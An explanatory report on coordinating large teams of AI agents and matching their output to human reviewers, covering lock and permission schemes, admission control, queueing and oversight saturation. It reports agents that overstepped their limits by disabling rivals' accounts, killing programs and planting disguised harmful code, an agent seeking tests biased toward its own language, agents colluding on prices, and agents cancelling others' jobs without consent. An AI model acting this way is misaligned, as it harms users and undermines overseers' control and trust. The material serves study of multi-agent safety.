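People did little during this run. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal. They occasionally encouraged the agents or commented on priorities, as in "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". They probably contributed most by recognising why the earlier attempts had failed and changing how the work was divided.

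Anthropic later repeated the proof with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents finished in 28.7 hours. They generated a third as much text as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. The agents used a common database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work, and they submitted their proofs to a common store of files.

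Agents that never edit the same file can still stop each other's work by using up a shared computer's memory, disk space or processing power. When agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart for this reason, a problem the sandboxes solved.

People did less during the second run but more beforehand. They gave the agents the theorem and 59 intermediate statements to prove, along with the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first proof. They also made one agent the lead and let it assign work to the other 999. Software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining. An automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, so no person had to approve each one.

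The second run is therefore weak evidence that agents can divide a large problem by themselves, because the milestones had already set many of the divisions. The newer model and the ready-made lemmas could also explain much of the gain in speed. The run shows that, given a list of milestones, a thousand agents can work for more than a day without anyone steering them. Preparing 60 statements takes the same human effort whether 100 or 1,000 agents work from them.

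### Sixteen agents with the same bug

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes what happened when work could no longer be divided among agents. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Over two weeks, they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of nearly $20,000.

The team had no lead agent. Each agent claimed a task by writing a file with the task's name in a shared folder, and if two claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. At first the work was easy to divide because there were hundreds of separate tests, and each agent could pick a different failing one. When the compiler passed 99 per cent of them, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program.

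Then the agents began compiling the core of the Linux operating system, which is effectively one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one. If they had been asking a person for help, that person might have received 16 requests about the same bug.

Carlini solved this by writing a test that compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new one. If the result worked, the bug was not in the files compiled with the new compiler. If it failed, the test could compile more of the files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent could then fix different bugs in different files.

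Some faults crossed even these boundaries, so Carlini still had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. Agents' changes can fail in the same way, so *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) scores each agent's edit alone and then the combined program. It merges the edits in three ways, one of which uses a model to resolve clashes, and counts a success if any merged version passes. An overseer who checks only each group's own results would miss failures that appear after merging.

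Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and did not supervise the agents as they worked. He looked for good test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block changes that did this. His workload grew more with the number of kinds of mistakes the agents made than with the number of agents.

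### Why proofs and code divide well

A puzzle in Simon's essay helps explain these successes. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Someone who can test only complete combinations will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500. Lean provides the equivalent of a perfectly reliable click for each lemma, because it can check one proof before the others are finished. Tests do the same for code, but only for the behaviour they cover.

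Proofs and code are also easy to copy, so each agent can change its own version and merge it later, and a person can throw away a bad version before it affects anyone. But agents can't each have their own copy of a bank balance or a negotiation with a supplier. If a marketing agent spends £10,000, everyone else has £10,000 less to spend, even if the agent's owner has kept its files separate.

A precise interface can even limit total human effort. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 per cent of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. On Prove2Me, people therefore check a project's goal, definitions and milestones, and leave the other lemmas to Lean. An agent that has not seen the original mathematics translates each formal statement back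 into ordinary mathematics, so that the reviewer can compare the translation with the original. The number of statements to check depends on the project, not on how many agents join. Few other kinds of work have a checker reliable enough to let people ignore everything between the milestones.

Creative work, for example, may divide into separate files but not into parts that someone can judge separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Agents running older models edited the same files and abandoned many conflicting changes. Agents running two newer models avoided this, mostly by each keeping to its own files. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and steep learning curves. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste, so isolation may not have been the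 cause, but having few conflicts clearly did not make a game good. Agents running Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the test, shared files and still merged most of their changes, so better models may need less separation.

### What isolation costs

Agents that can't see each other's work may repeat it. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code because the others often rewrote functions that already existed. Chen and colleagues warn that several agents may formalise the same lemma in incompatible ways, so that none can build on the others' versions. Copies of one model are especially likely to duplicate work because they tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started one of Anthropic's game projects together, 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name. A shared list of tasks and finished results prevents much of this, but agents have to search it and keep it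 current.

Missing information is hard to notice. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which house to buy. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. With most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of cases, although one agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 reached about 85 per cent. These agents could talk to each other, so letting separate groups communicate does not ensure that they share the important fact. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls the general problem a coordination tax, because agents must compress what they know into messages.

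Assigning each agent a fixed area can also leave problems outside those areas unnoticed. In another Anthropic experiment, independent agents searched assigned parts of 15 software projects for security flaws and found 21. A team of 45 agents that could choose where to search and discuss their findings found 266, using about four times as much computation. Roughly half of the 266 were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so even the team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found.

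Separation can also discourage agents from taking on difficult problems. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that agents without assigned roles avoided conflict by choosing small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the project as a whole. It then assigned one agent to plan and another to lead the work. Someone likewise has to be responsible for problems that belong to no single group, or the project can fail even though each overseer sees few problems.

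Simon recognised that a hierarchical outline tends to lose the details of how parts in different branches relate, but he thought this loss was usually small. Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, considers this a little optimistic, because links across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. A link that causes one conflict a year adds almost nothing to average workload, but that conflict could be the most serious of the year. In Washington, the helicopter route and the runway approach each worked on most days, but they were dangerous where they crossed.

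Sometimes it is better to use fewer agents. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* identifies a level of model ability beyond which extra agents are unlikely to improve results. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 94 per cent of validation cases on two benchmarks of software and command-line tasks. If one agent can do the job as well as ten, running only one removes both individual escalations and conflicts, which dividing the ten into groups cannot do.

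## Which rules prevent conflicts between agents before a person must settle them?

However well a developer divides agents into groups, some groups will still share resources. In the online shop, the agents that charge cards, issue refunds and set prices all depend on the payment service. Rules fixed in advance can keep many of their conflicts from reaching the developer, as with procedural separation of aircraft over the ocean.

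Suppose a refund agent is adding refunds to the payment service while a price agent is changing its stored amounts from pounds to pence. At 10:00 the refund agent reads the code and finds amounts in pounds. At 10:05 the price agent switches them to pence. At 10:10 the refund agent finishes code that still expects pounds, so a customer who paid £20 gets back £2,000. Each agent has done its task and reports success. The developer has to discover the error, trace it to the two changes and decide how to repair it.

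### Claims that expire

An exclusive claim, which programmers call a lock, lets only one agent at a time change a resource. The refund agent claims the payment service at 10:00 for 30 minutes. When the price agent asks for it, the software refuses, and the price agent waits or takes another task. The refund agent releases the claim when it finishes, or renews it if it needs longer. If it crashes, the claim expires at 10:30. Either way, the price agent then starts from the current refund code and can adapt it to pence.

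Locks make agents wait. A database usually holds a lock for milliseconds, but an agent may take minutes between reading a file and changing it. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an early system at Cursor in which agents used a lock to take turns at a shared file of tasks. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Some held the lock too long or never released it, and others changed the file without it. Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more prompting did not help.

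Expiry frees forgotten claims but can also let an agent save outdated work. If the refund agent is still running but slow, its claim runs out at 10:30, the price agent takes over, and at 10:35 the refund agent saves its outdated work. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) addresses this with an established method from distributed computing. Every new claim gets a higher number, and the software rejects any change that carries an older number.

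Two agents can also deadlock. If the refund agent holds the payment service and needs the order records, while the price agent holds the order records and needs the payment service, neither can continue. Their holds eventually expire, which frees them, but one may have to start again.

Smaller claims reduce waiting but prevent fewer conflicts. Carlini's 16 agents claimed tasks rather than files, so they could all work at once, but their changes often conflicted when they merged them. The agents resolved those conflicts themselves.

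### One writer per resource

Giving each agent lasting control of its own code means agents don't have to claim it repeatedly. Only the price agent may change the code that stores amounts, and only the refund agent may change the refund code. Neither can overwrite the other's work, but each must ask the other for any change it needs in the other's code. The £2,000 refund still happens under this rule, because the refund agent wrote only to its own file and went wrong by relying on something it had read ten minutes earlier.

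In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced the same kind of failure on a live Kubernetes cluster, a system that runs many services together. One agent had to find and repair services that were running a faulty version. Another had to make a trial copy of one service for the next release. The second agent copied the service before it was repaired, and the first had listed the services to repair before the copy existed. The two agents never changed the same object, and both reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version and was due to serve customers. Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have done no better, because every step was correct when the agent took it.

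### Narrow permissions

Permissions let software block actions that an agent's instructions only discourage. The refund agent might be allowed to read the price code and add to the refund code, but not to delete files or send money. Nikolaev's system has separate permissions for writing, deleting and renaming.

Nobody knows exactly what a task will need. If the refund agent finds that it must also change the receipts page, narrow permissions stop it halfway and someone has to decide what happens next. Broad permissions avoid this but prevent few conflicts. As a compromise, Nikolaev has each agent declare the changes it will certainly make and those it might make. The software reserves only the certain ones. When the agent attempts one of the others, the software checks it against everyone's current work and allows or refuses it.

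Nikolaev tried this on six pairs of tasks from the CooperBench benchmark. The best coding agents lose nearly half their capability on that benchmark when they work in pairs, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*. Two of the six pairs succeeded without coordination. When the software reserved every possible change from the start, all six succeeded, but the agents in each pair had to take turns. When it reserved possible changes only as they came up, half the pairs could work in parallel, but only three succeeded. In those runs, the software also stopped two agents for changes they had not declared.

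Simply making the agents take turns gave four successes. The strictest version also made every pair take turns, so the gap between four and six successes may be chance. Nikolaev presents the trial as a check that the mechanisms run, and the results can't support a broader claim.

### A fixed order

Ranking agents before work starts can prevent deadlock. If each agent waits only for those ranked above it, they can't end up waiting for each other in a circle. But if a developer ranks the price agent above the refund agent, an urgent refund fix may have to wait for a routine price change. The last agent in a long ranking may also wait a very long time.

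Lyu and colleagues rank the agents but let them start at the same time. When the price agent switches to pence, the software notifies the refund agent, which has read those amounts and comes later in the order. The refund agent judges whether the change affects its plan and corrects any affected lines. If the refund agent has already changed something that the price agent should have changed first, the software undoes the refund agent's change and then applies both changes in order. Every action therefore needs a prepared way to reverse it. The software holds back actions that can't be reversed, such as sending an email or making a payment, until all agents earlier in the order have finished.

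Notifications work only with the ranking, because without it two agents could adapt to each other's latest changes endlessly.

The researchers compared this method with two standard database methods, locking and abort-and-retry. Abort-and-retry lets agents work freely, then discards and restarts an agent's work if something the agent read has changed. In the table, the middle columns are for the trial-copy case, and the last column is an average over ten cases.

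| Method | Time | Right result? | Average speed relative to taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 50.2 s | Yes | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | About 1.5 |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Yes | 1.04 |
| Abort and retry | 63.7 s | Yes | 0.93 |
| Fixed order with notifications | 32.8 s | Yes | 1.4 |

Locks caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial, mainly because agents read widely before they start and so lock many things. Abort and retry used 1.83 times as much text as taking turns. Without coordination, only 13 per cent of trials ended correctly. The fixed order came within 5 per cent of taking turns. The gap came from five trials out of 100 in which an agent received a notification and wrongly decided that it didn't matter, a mistake that a person might never hear of.

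Each case had only two agents, and the researchers designed it to make them conflict. The results therefore compare ways of handling conflicts but don't show how common conflicts are.

### Declarations in a set form

Agents can declare their plans in a standard form before they start work. In Nikolaev's format, an agent states which version of the code it starts from, what it will change, what it relies on and which tests its work must pass. If the refund agent declares that it relies on the format of stored amounts, software can flag the price agent's planned change before either agent writes anything. *ATM* (2026) describes a comparable check that sorts planned changes into those that can run in parallel, those that must run in a set order and those it must block. This check works only among agents in one controlled workspace, so it doesn't prevent conflicts between separate copies of a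 project.

A form covers only what agents declare, so it will miss the refund agent's dependence on pounds if that agent doesn't recognise it. Nikolaev's planning model made the opposite mistake, listing so many possible changes that the strict version could let almost nothing run in parallel.

A message that follows a fixed format can still be false. Anthropic had agents choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As that scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. The agents could have identified the liar because its reports contradicted the others.

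### Staging changes before they take effect

With staging, agents' changes first go into a test copy of the service, where software combines the two agents' work and runs the tests. If a test refund for a £20 order comes out as £2,000, the change never reaches customers. Nikolaev's system freezes each agent's work before testing and later applies exactly the version it tested.

Staging can catch conflicts that every earlier rule missed, but all work must pass through one check. Cursor first had an agent check and merge everyone's changes. With hundreds of workers, that agent became a bottleneck, and Lin removed it. He also tried requiring every change to leave the whole program free of errors, but a single typo could then halt the system, and many agents would rush to fix it and overwrite each other's work. He chose to accept a small, steady number of errors and suggests a clean-up before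 release.

That choice is reasonable for the experimental web browser the agents were building, but much less so for payments. Some work can't go through staging at all, because an agent can't move a customer's real money in a test copy of their bank account.

### When agents make their own arrangements

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, the source of the scout test, mostly concerns agents that had few rules for preventing conflicts. The 45 agents that searched for software flaws did well. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. They also hardly depended on each other, since a flaw that one agent missed didn't harm another's work.

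The agents that built fantasy games did depend on each other. In teams of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into the shared code, and agents running Opus 4.6 opened 980. They closed few of them, and the share they merged fell as teams grew from 10 agents to 80. Anthropic tried telling the agents which teams to form, and telling them all to take assignments from one "CEO" agent. Neither instruction made much difference. Roles did help at Cursor, where the software enforced them. Each worker had its own copy of the code, could not talk to other workers and reported only to the planner that had set its task. The models and projects also differed, so enforcement may not fully explain why roles helped there.

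Agents can swamp a shared resource with requests if they have no agreed order for using it. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Agents can also cooperate where they should compete, and an overseer who only counts conflicts would miss it. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Competing sellers should undercut each other until prices are close to cost. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

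The worst conflicts came from incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python service, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. It ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each. With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing rival programs, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's work.

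Some runs ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended when all but one agent gave up, or when all three agreed to a truce. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent first locked the others out and then relented. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unsettled when time ran out.

In many truces, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the problem and asked for a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest over which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

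Anthropic did not try to prevent these conflicts with rules. Narrow permissions would probably have stopped the lockouts, which were possible because agents had administrator rights on the shared machine. Letting one agent claim the service exclusively would have stopped the conflict over it, but the first agent to claim it would have chosen the language. When three users want three different languages, a person has to choose. Under a good rule, that person would get one question in the first few minutes, before any sabotage.

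### One agent each, or one for everyone

More often, people's requests are compatible in principle but compete for something scarce. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated this in 77 scenarios across four settings. In some runs each person had their own agent, and in others one agent served everyone. The table gives results for two Claude models, with separate agents that could message each other.

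| Setting | Measure of success | Opus 5, separate | Opus 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, separate | Sonnet 5, one for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing jobs on a shared budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release with limited testing capacity | Value of changes merged in time, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
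| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |
| Group meals and trips | Runs that honoured one person's particular request | 44% | 88% | 37% | 75% |

A single agent serving everyone did better in all four settings. The clinic comparison is somewhat biased in its favour, because the researchers kept only scenarios that a single Sonnet 5 agent could usually handle. Different remedies worked in different settings.

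With a shared budget, the main problem was that no agent took charge. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents often did too much, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. The tool let any agent cancel any job.

Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams serving four or eight people did better than the single agent, whether only the lead could change jobs or it just gave advice. However, the comparison favors the lead, because the single agent was told only to do its best for everyone.

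In the hardest software release scenario, adding a lead without further guidance reduced Opus 5 teams from 65 to 38 per cent of the best result. When the release manager gave them a clear order of priority, Opus 5 agents reached 97 per cent without a lead. Sonnet 5 agents reached 95 per cent when they were also told to drop the last change on the list. Each test had only four or five runs, but the gains are large, and one decision by a person covered every agent.

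Clinic agents did better when their instructions told them to look for a routine appointment they could move before offering anything else, and to book before ending the call. Together with a rule about acting on what relatives said, these instructions raised success to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and 92 per cent for Sonnet 5. In the same runs, letting agents message each other did not help, probably because the calendar and patient notes already contained the important facts. Opus 5 agents succeeded 70 per cent of the time with messaging and 81 per cent without it.

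**Group orders.** An agent would often place the order before it had read its messages. Someone had sent it the request in at least 94 per cent of completed runs, but it had the request in view in only 47 to 67 per cent. The researchers reran the failed orders with different remedies:

| Remedy | Failed Opus 5 runs rescued | Failed Sonnet 5 runs rescued |
|---|---|---|
| None, just a second attempt | 46% | 30% |
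| Only a lead may place the order | 47% | 29% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73% | 62% |

Written house rules helped less, even though they told agents not to change another person's items without asking that person's agent, and not to order until everyone had something. In fresh runs with these rules, the share of requests honoured rose from 44 to 58 per cent for Opus 5 and from 37 to 61 per cent for Sonnet 5, still well below the single agent. When agents spoiled a request by changing someone else's items, more than 90 per cent of those changes still came before any message from the owner's agent. A software-enforced check seems safer than a written rule, although the rescue rates and the fresh runs are not directly comparable.

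### Do fewer conflicts mean less work for people?

Fixed priorities have the best support of these rules, since they helped with two quite different kinds of task in experiments by Lyu and colleagues and by Paliskara and colleagues. Locks and abort-and-retry come from databases, and tests with agents count against both. Numbered claims, standard declarations and staging also come from database and software practice. Nikolaev has built them for agents, but nobody has measured what each contributes. Most of the evidence on permissions describes damage that agents did when they had too many.

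None of these experiments timed a person's work. The users in *Worse Together* were simulated, and the tests by Lyu and by Nikolaev had no overseers. Cursor comes closest to providing evidence. In a week-long run, its agents made as many as 1,000 changes an hour, and Lin reports that nobody had to intervene. He had redesigned the system several times beforehand, though, and he credits its division into planners and workers rather than any rule about conflicts. When Cursor's agents spent three weeks converting the company's own code to a different framework, the result still needed careful review.

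Rules can also create work, because an agent that can't get a claim or a permission may ask a person for help. At the earlier illustrative rates, 100 agents cause 49.5 conflicts an hour, which take 198 minutes to settle. Rules that prevented nine in ten would save 178 of those minutes. If each request for help took 4 minutes, 45 requests an hour would cancel the saving. The 100 agents would make that many if each asked about once every two and a quarter hours.

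Larger teams have more to gain from the same rules. With 400 agents, the rules would save about 2,870 minutes an hour, and requests at the same rate per agent would take about 710 minutes. The true gain would probably be smaller, because each agent would be refused more often when more agents compete for one service.

A claim can also turn scattered conflicts into a sudden burst of requests for help. If an agent crashes while it has a claim on the payment service, every other agent that needs the service may stop and ask the developer for help within a few minutes. A short expiry on claims can release the service before the developer hears of the problem, provided the waiting agents don't report it first.

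## How can agents' activity be matched to the people available?

Even when groups and standing rules work well, agents still send some decisions to people. Admission control, the counterpart of flow management in aviation, limits how many agents or tasks may start or proceed. It aims to keep the work that agents create below what the available overseers can handle. It also has to leave overseers some spare time, because decisions arrive unevenly.

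### Why waits grow so quickly near full load

Utilisation is the review work that arrives in a period divided by the amount reviewers can do in that period. In the opening example, each agent escalates once every two hours and each escalation takes 4 minutes. If the agents never conflict, 24 of them create 48 minutes of work an hour, which gives one overseer a utilisation of 80 per cent.

She still has 12 free minutes an hour, but a queue forms whenever several escalations arrive close together. In the simplest queue model, the average wait before she starts on an escalation is

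wait = t·u/(1 − u)

where *t* is the average time per escalation and *u* is utilisation. With 24 agents, that is 4 × 0.8/0.2 = 16 minutes. As *u* approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and the wait grows without limit:

| Agents | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 min |
| 21 | 70% | 9 min |
| 24 | 80% | 16 min |
| 27 | 90% | 36 min |
| 28 | 93% | 56 min |
| 29 | 97% | 116 min |

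Going from 24 agents to 28 adds a sixth to the overseer's work but more than triples the wait. With 30 agents, the overseer has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell, so the queue tends to keep growing.

The model assumes that escalations arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and that one overseer handles them in order without a break. It also assumes that most take less than 4 minutes to handle, but a few take much longer. If every escalation took exactly 4 minutes, the waits would be half as long. Correlated escalations would make the waits longer.

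The model also assumes that agents carry on with other tasks while they wait. If each agent instead stops and sends no new requests until it gets an answer, the average wait falls to about 8 minutes with 24 agents and 13 with 28. But adding agents then soon stops increasing the total work done. With 60 agents, each would wait about two hours for every two hours it worked, and together they would finish no more work than 30 agents that never had to wait.

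Conflicts between agents reduce the number that one overseer can handle. At the opening example's rate of one conflict per pair of agents every hundred hours, 20 agents keep the overseer busy 79 per cent of the time, and requests wait an average of 15 minutes. With 24 agents, those figures rise to 98 per cent and about four hours. The overseer's working hours matter even more. If agents run day and night but she works eight hours, eight agents take up 80 per cent of her working time even without conflicts, and requests made in the evening wait until morning.

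Overseers who share a queue cope better with bursts. Two overseers with 56 agents between them have the same utilisation as one with 28, but the average wait falls from 56 minutes to 27. However, each overseer has to understand the work of all 56 agents, which undoes part of the benefit of dividing the agents into groups.

### Limits on agents and unfinished work

The crudest limit is a cap on how many agents run at once. It is easy to check, and it reduces both conflicts and individual escalations. But the number of agents doesn't reflect how difficult their work is. One agent that changes customer records may need more of the developer's attention than ten that write product descriptions.

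A limit on unfinished work automatically adjusts how often tasks start to how hard they are to review. Suppose the developer allows 12 tasks to be in progress or awaiting her review, so a new one starts only when she finishes reviewing an old one. If reviews are harder than expected, fewer tasks start. This suits coding, where review has become the slow step. Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review* that an agent can produce a thousand lines of code in less time than he needs to read a paragraph. Without a limit, finished changes would pile up and go out of date as other agents altered the code around them.

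A rate limit restricts how many requests an agent or group of agents may send in an hour. If an agent runs into trouble and sends 12 requests in a minute, the software can pass them on one every five minutes. This lowers the peak number of requests, but it lowers the total only if the agent solves some of its problems while it waits. An agent that has used up its allowance must not go ahead without an answer, because it would then be taking actions that nobody had time to check.

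An overseer who handles related requests in one batch has to recall what the agents were doing only once. If recalling this takes 2 of the 4 minutes spent on each request, four requests about the payment service take 10 minutes together instead of 16. If the overseer could batch all requests this way, 28 agents would create 35 minutes of work an hour for the overseer instead of 56, without doing any less themselves. However, agents have to wait for a batch to fill, and an overseer who sees four similar requests may read only the first one carefully.

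### Holding tasks before they start

Holding a task back before it starts is usually safer than pausing it midway, much as delaying a flight at the gate is safer than letting it circle. Agents are easier to pause than aircraft because they don't run out of fuel, but a half-finished task can still cause trouble. The price agent may have a claim on the payment service when it's paused, or may have converted only half of the stored amounts to pence. What it read earlier may also be out of date by the time it resumes.

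Stopping a lead agent carries an extra risk because the agents it launched can keep running, unseen and with nobody in charge of them, as Reid and colleagues describe. They recommend that shutting down a lead agent also shut down every agent below it, that agents expire after a set time, and that platforms cap how many can run at once. People must still stop an agent midway if it is doing damage, and delaying an urgent security fix could do more harm than letting the fix go ahead.

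An organisation can schedule agents' tasks around the time its overseers have for review, much as the FAA sets a flight's departure time from its slot in the air. If a developer can review a change at 15:00 and the task takes about two hours, the agent should start at 13:00. If each change needs 12 minutes of review and she sets aside 48 minutes an hour, four tasks can start every hour.

Matching agents' activity to the people available requires a forecast of how much review each task will need. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes estimating this from features that software can count. For a patent application, these are the numbers of claims, pages and cited references. The method divides each count by the median for past applications, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results to get a score. An application with twice the usual number of claims and three times the usual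 length scores 6, if both features have equal weight. Multiplying makes sense because an examiner compares each claim with each reference. For code, the counts could be the files changed and the lines added.

Naito has not tested the score against actual review times. Any count also encourages evasion. When the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. An agent limited to a set number of code changes could likewise merge five changes into one.

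### Why limiting reviewers' hours is not enough

Naito also shows why an organisation has to limit what enters review, and not just how long reviewers work. If the backlog would take *Q* hours to clear, new work adds *A* hours and reviewers can do *K* hours in the period, then

new backlog = max(0, Q + A − K)

A rule that nobody reviews for more than *K* hours protects reviewers however much work arrives, but the backlog grows without limit if *A* stays above *K*. With 35 agents that never conflict, the overseer in the example would get 70 minutes of work an hour and fall 80 minutes further behind every eight-hour day.

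Adding reviewers may only postpone the problem. If review work grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling capacity once delays overload by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95 per cent cut in the workload delays it by only 11.4 years. Admission control, which limits how much work is let in, lasts as long as people enforce it, but if demand keeps growing, it must admit a shrinking share of tasks. It can therefore bound the peak load and the load on each overseer, but it bounds total human effort only if the organisation leaves some tasks undone.

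Naito focuses mainly on patent offices, courts and academic publishing, where anyone may submit. In 2026, for example, the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. A company that runs its own agents has an easier job because it can start fewer of them.

### How to tell that reviewers have reached their limit

Queue length is a useful sign of overload only while reviewers keep checking properly. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute call it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster and in greater volume than people can follow. Automation bias and approval fatigue can then weaken reviews for a long time before a serious failure gets through.

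Their main remedy is the maximum load per reviewer described earlier, with a separate threshold for each level of risk. They suggest tracking six signals:

| Signal | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Age of requests in the queue | If it rises, work is arriving faster than reviewers clear it |
| Approvals per hour | If they rise, reviewers have more work or are taking less care |
| Time spent on each request | If it falls, requests are simpler or reviewers are skimming |
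| Escalation rate | If it rises, agents are meeting more problems or asking too readily |
| Share of decisions that reviewers override | If it falls, agents have improved or scrutiny has weakened |
| Share of planted errors found | If it falls, oversight has probably got worse |

Several of these measures can appear to improve for bad reasons. Suppose the overseer of 28 agents starts to skim and spends 2 minutes on each escalation instead of 4. Her utilisation falls from 93 per cent to 47, and the average wait falls from 56 minutes to under 2. She may be missing more errors than before, and finding out requires planting errors for her to catch.

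Exceeding the threshold must trigger delays, pauses or more reviewers, whereas the FAA's sector threshold only alerts people. In a sudden overload, slowing or pausing agents is probably more useful than adding reviewers, because a new reviewer first has to learn what the agents are doing. Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to have the authority to stop agents, revoke their access to tools and undo staged changes. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) similarly recommends assigning oversight only to people with enough time, training and authority to intervene.

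Reid and colleagues offer the thresholds as guidance, but they don't suggest a number or report any test of them. Naito proposes that an organisation find its own threshold by plotting reviewers' daily workload against their error rate, then keep the workload below the point where errors begin to rise.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated what could happen beyond that point. One simulated reviewer judges the first 25 actions perfectly, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to a floor of 20 per cent. The test used 125 mostly difficult actions by coding agents. When software sent all of them to the reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent only 64 per cent of the actions and approved the rest automatically, the share of dangerous actions that got through fell to 42 per cent.

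The simulation shows that more review can make a system less safe if people tire in this way. But Turan assumed the rate of tiring and knows of no study that has measured it in people who review agents' actions. An organisation therefore has to guess at a threshold until it has its own records.

### What trading pauses show about slowing machines down

Stock exchanges have more experience of slowing actors that work at machine speed. After the flash crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell faster than ever before, US regulators introduced automatic five-minute pauses for individual stocks. Originally, a pause began if a stock rose or fell more than 10 per cent within five minutes. The exchange executes no trades during a pause, but traders and their programs can still submit and cancel orders.

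Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, compared 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange between June 2010 and June 2014 with similar price movements from before the pause rule. Traders used the pauses to place orders against the trend, which helped prices settle at a new level. But prices fluctuated more before a pause and for up to 30 minutes afterwards, and trading became more expensive. The greater fluctuation before a pause fits the "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a pause rush to act before it starts.

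Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, reached a more favourable result for the 500 most valuable companies on the Tokyo exchange between 2014 and 2021. The shocks that cause pauses also cause fluctuations, so the fact that paused stocks fluctuate more than others after trading resumes doesn't show that pauses are to blame. To isolate the effect of a pause, the researchers used the fact that Tokyo sets its triggers in yen, which means some stocks need a larger percentage change than others to trigger a pause, simply because of their price. They found that a pause reduced fluctuations over the next half hour by about 31 per cent and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Pauses helped less with volatile stocks that had been falling, particularly when the whole market was falling too.

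Kasahara and Yamada suggest that other changes in the market may have distorted the Nasdaq comparison, since it compared two different periods. The pauses also work differently. A Tokyo pause can end as soon as enough opposing orders arrive, and half of the pauses at the morning opening end within about three minutes. This flexibility could explain part of Tokyo's better result, but neither study tests this.

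A badly designed restart can cause another halt. *Call Auction Volatility Extensions* describes a morning when trading in more than a thousand securities halted, and hundreds of them halted repeatedly before prices settled. A limit on opening prices had prevented them from adjusting fully. If agents all resume at once after a pause, they could likewise recreate the overload that stopped them. Fixing the cause first and then restarting the agents a few at a time would be safer.

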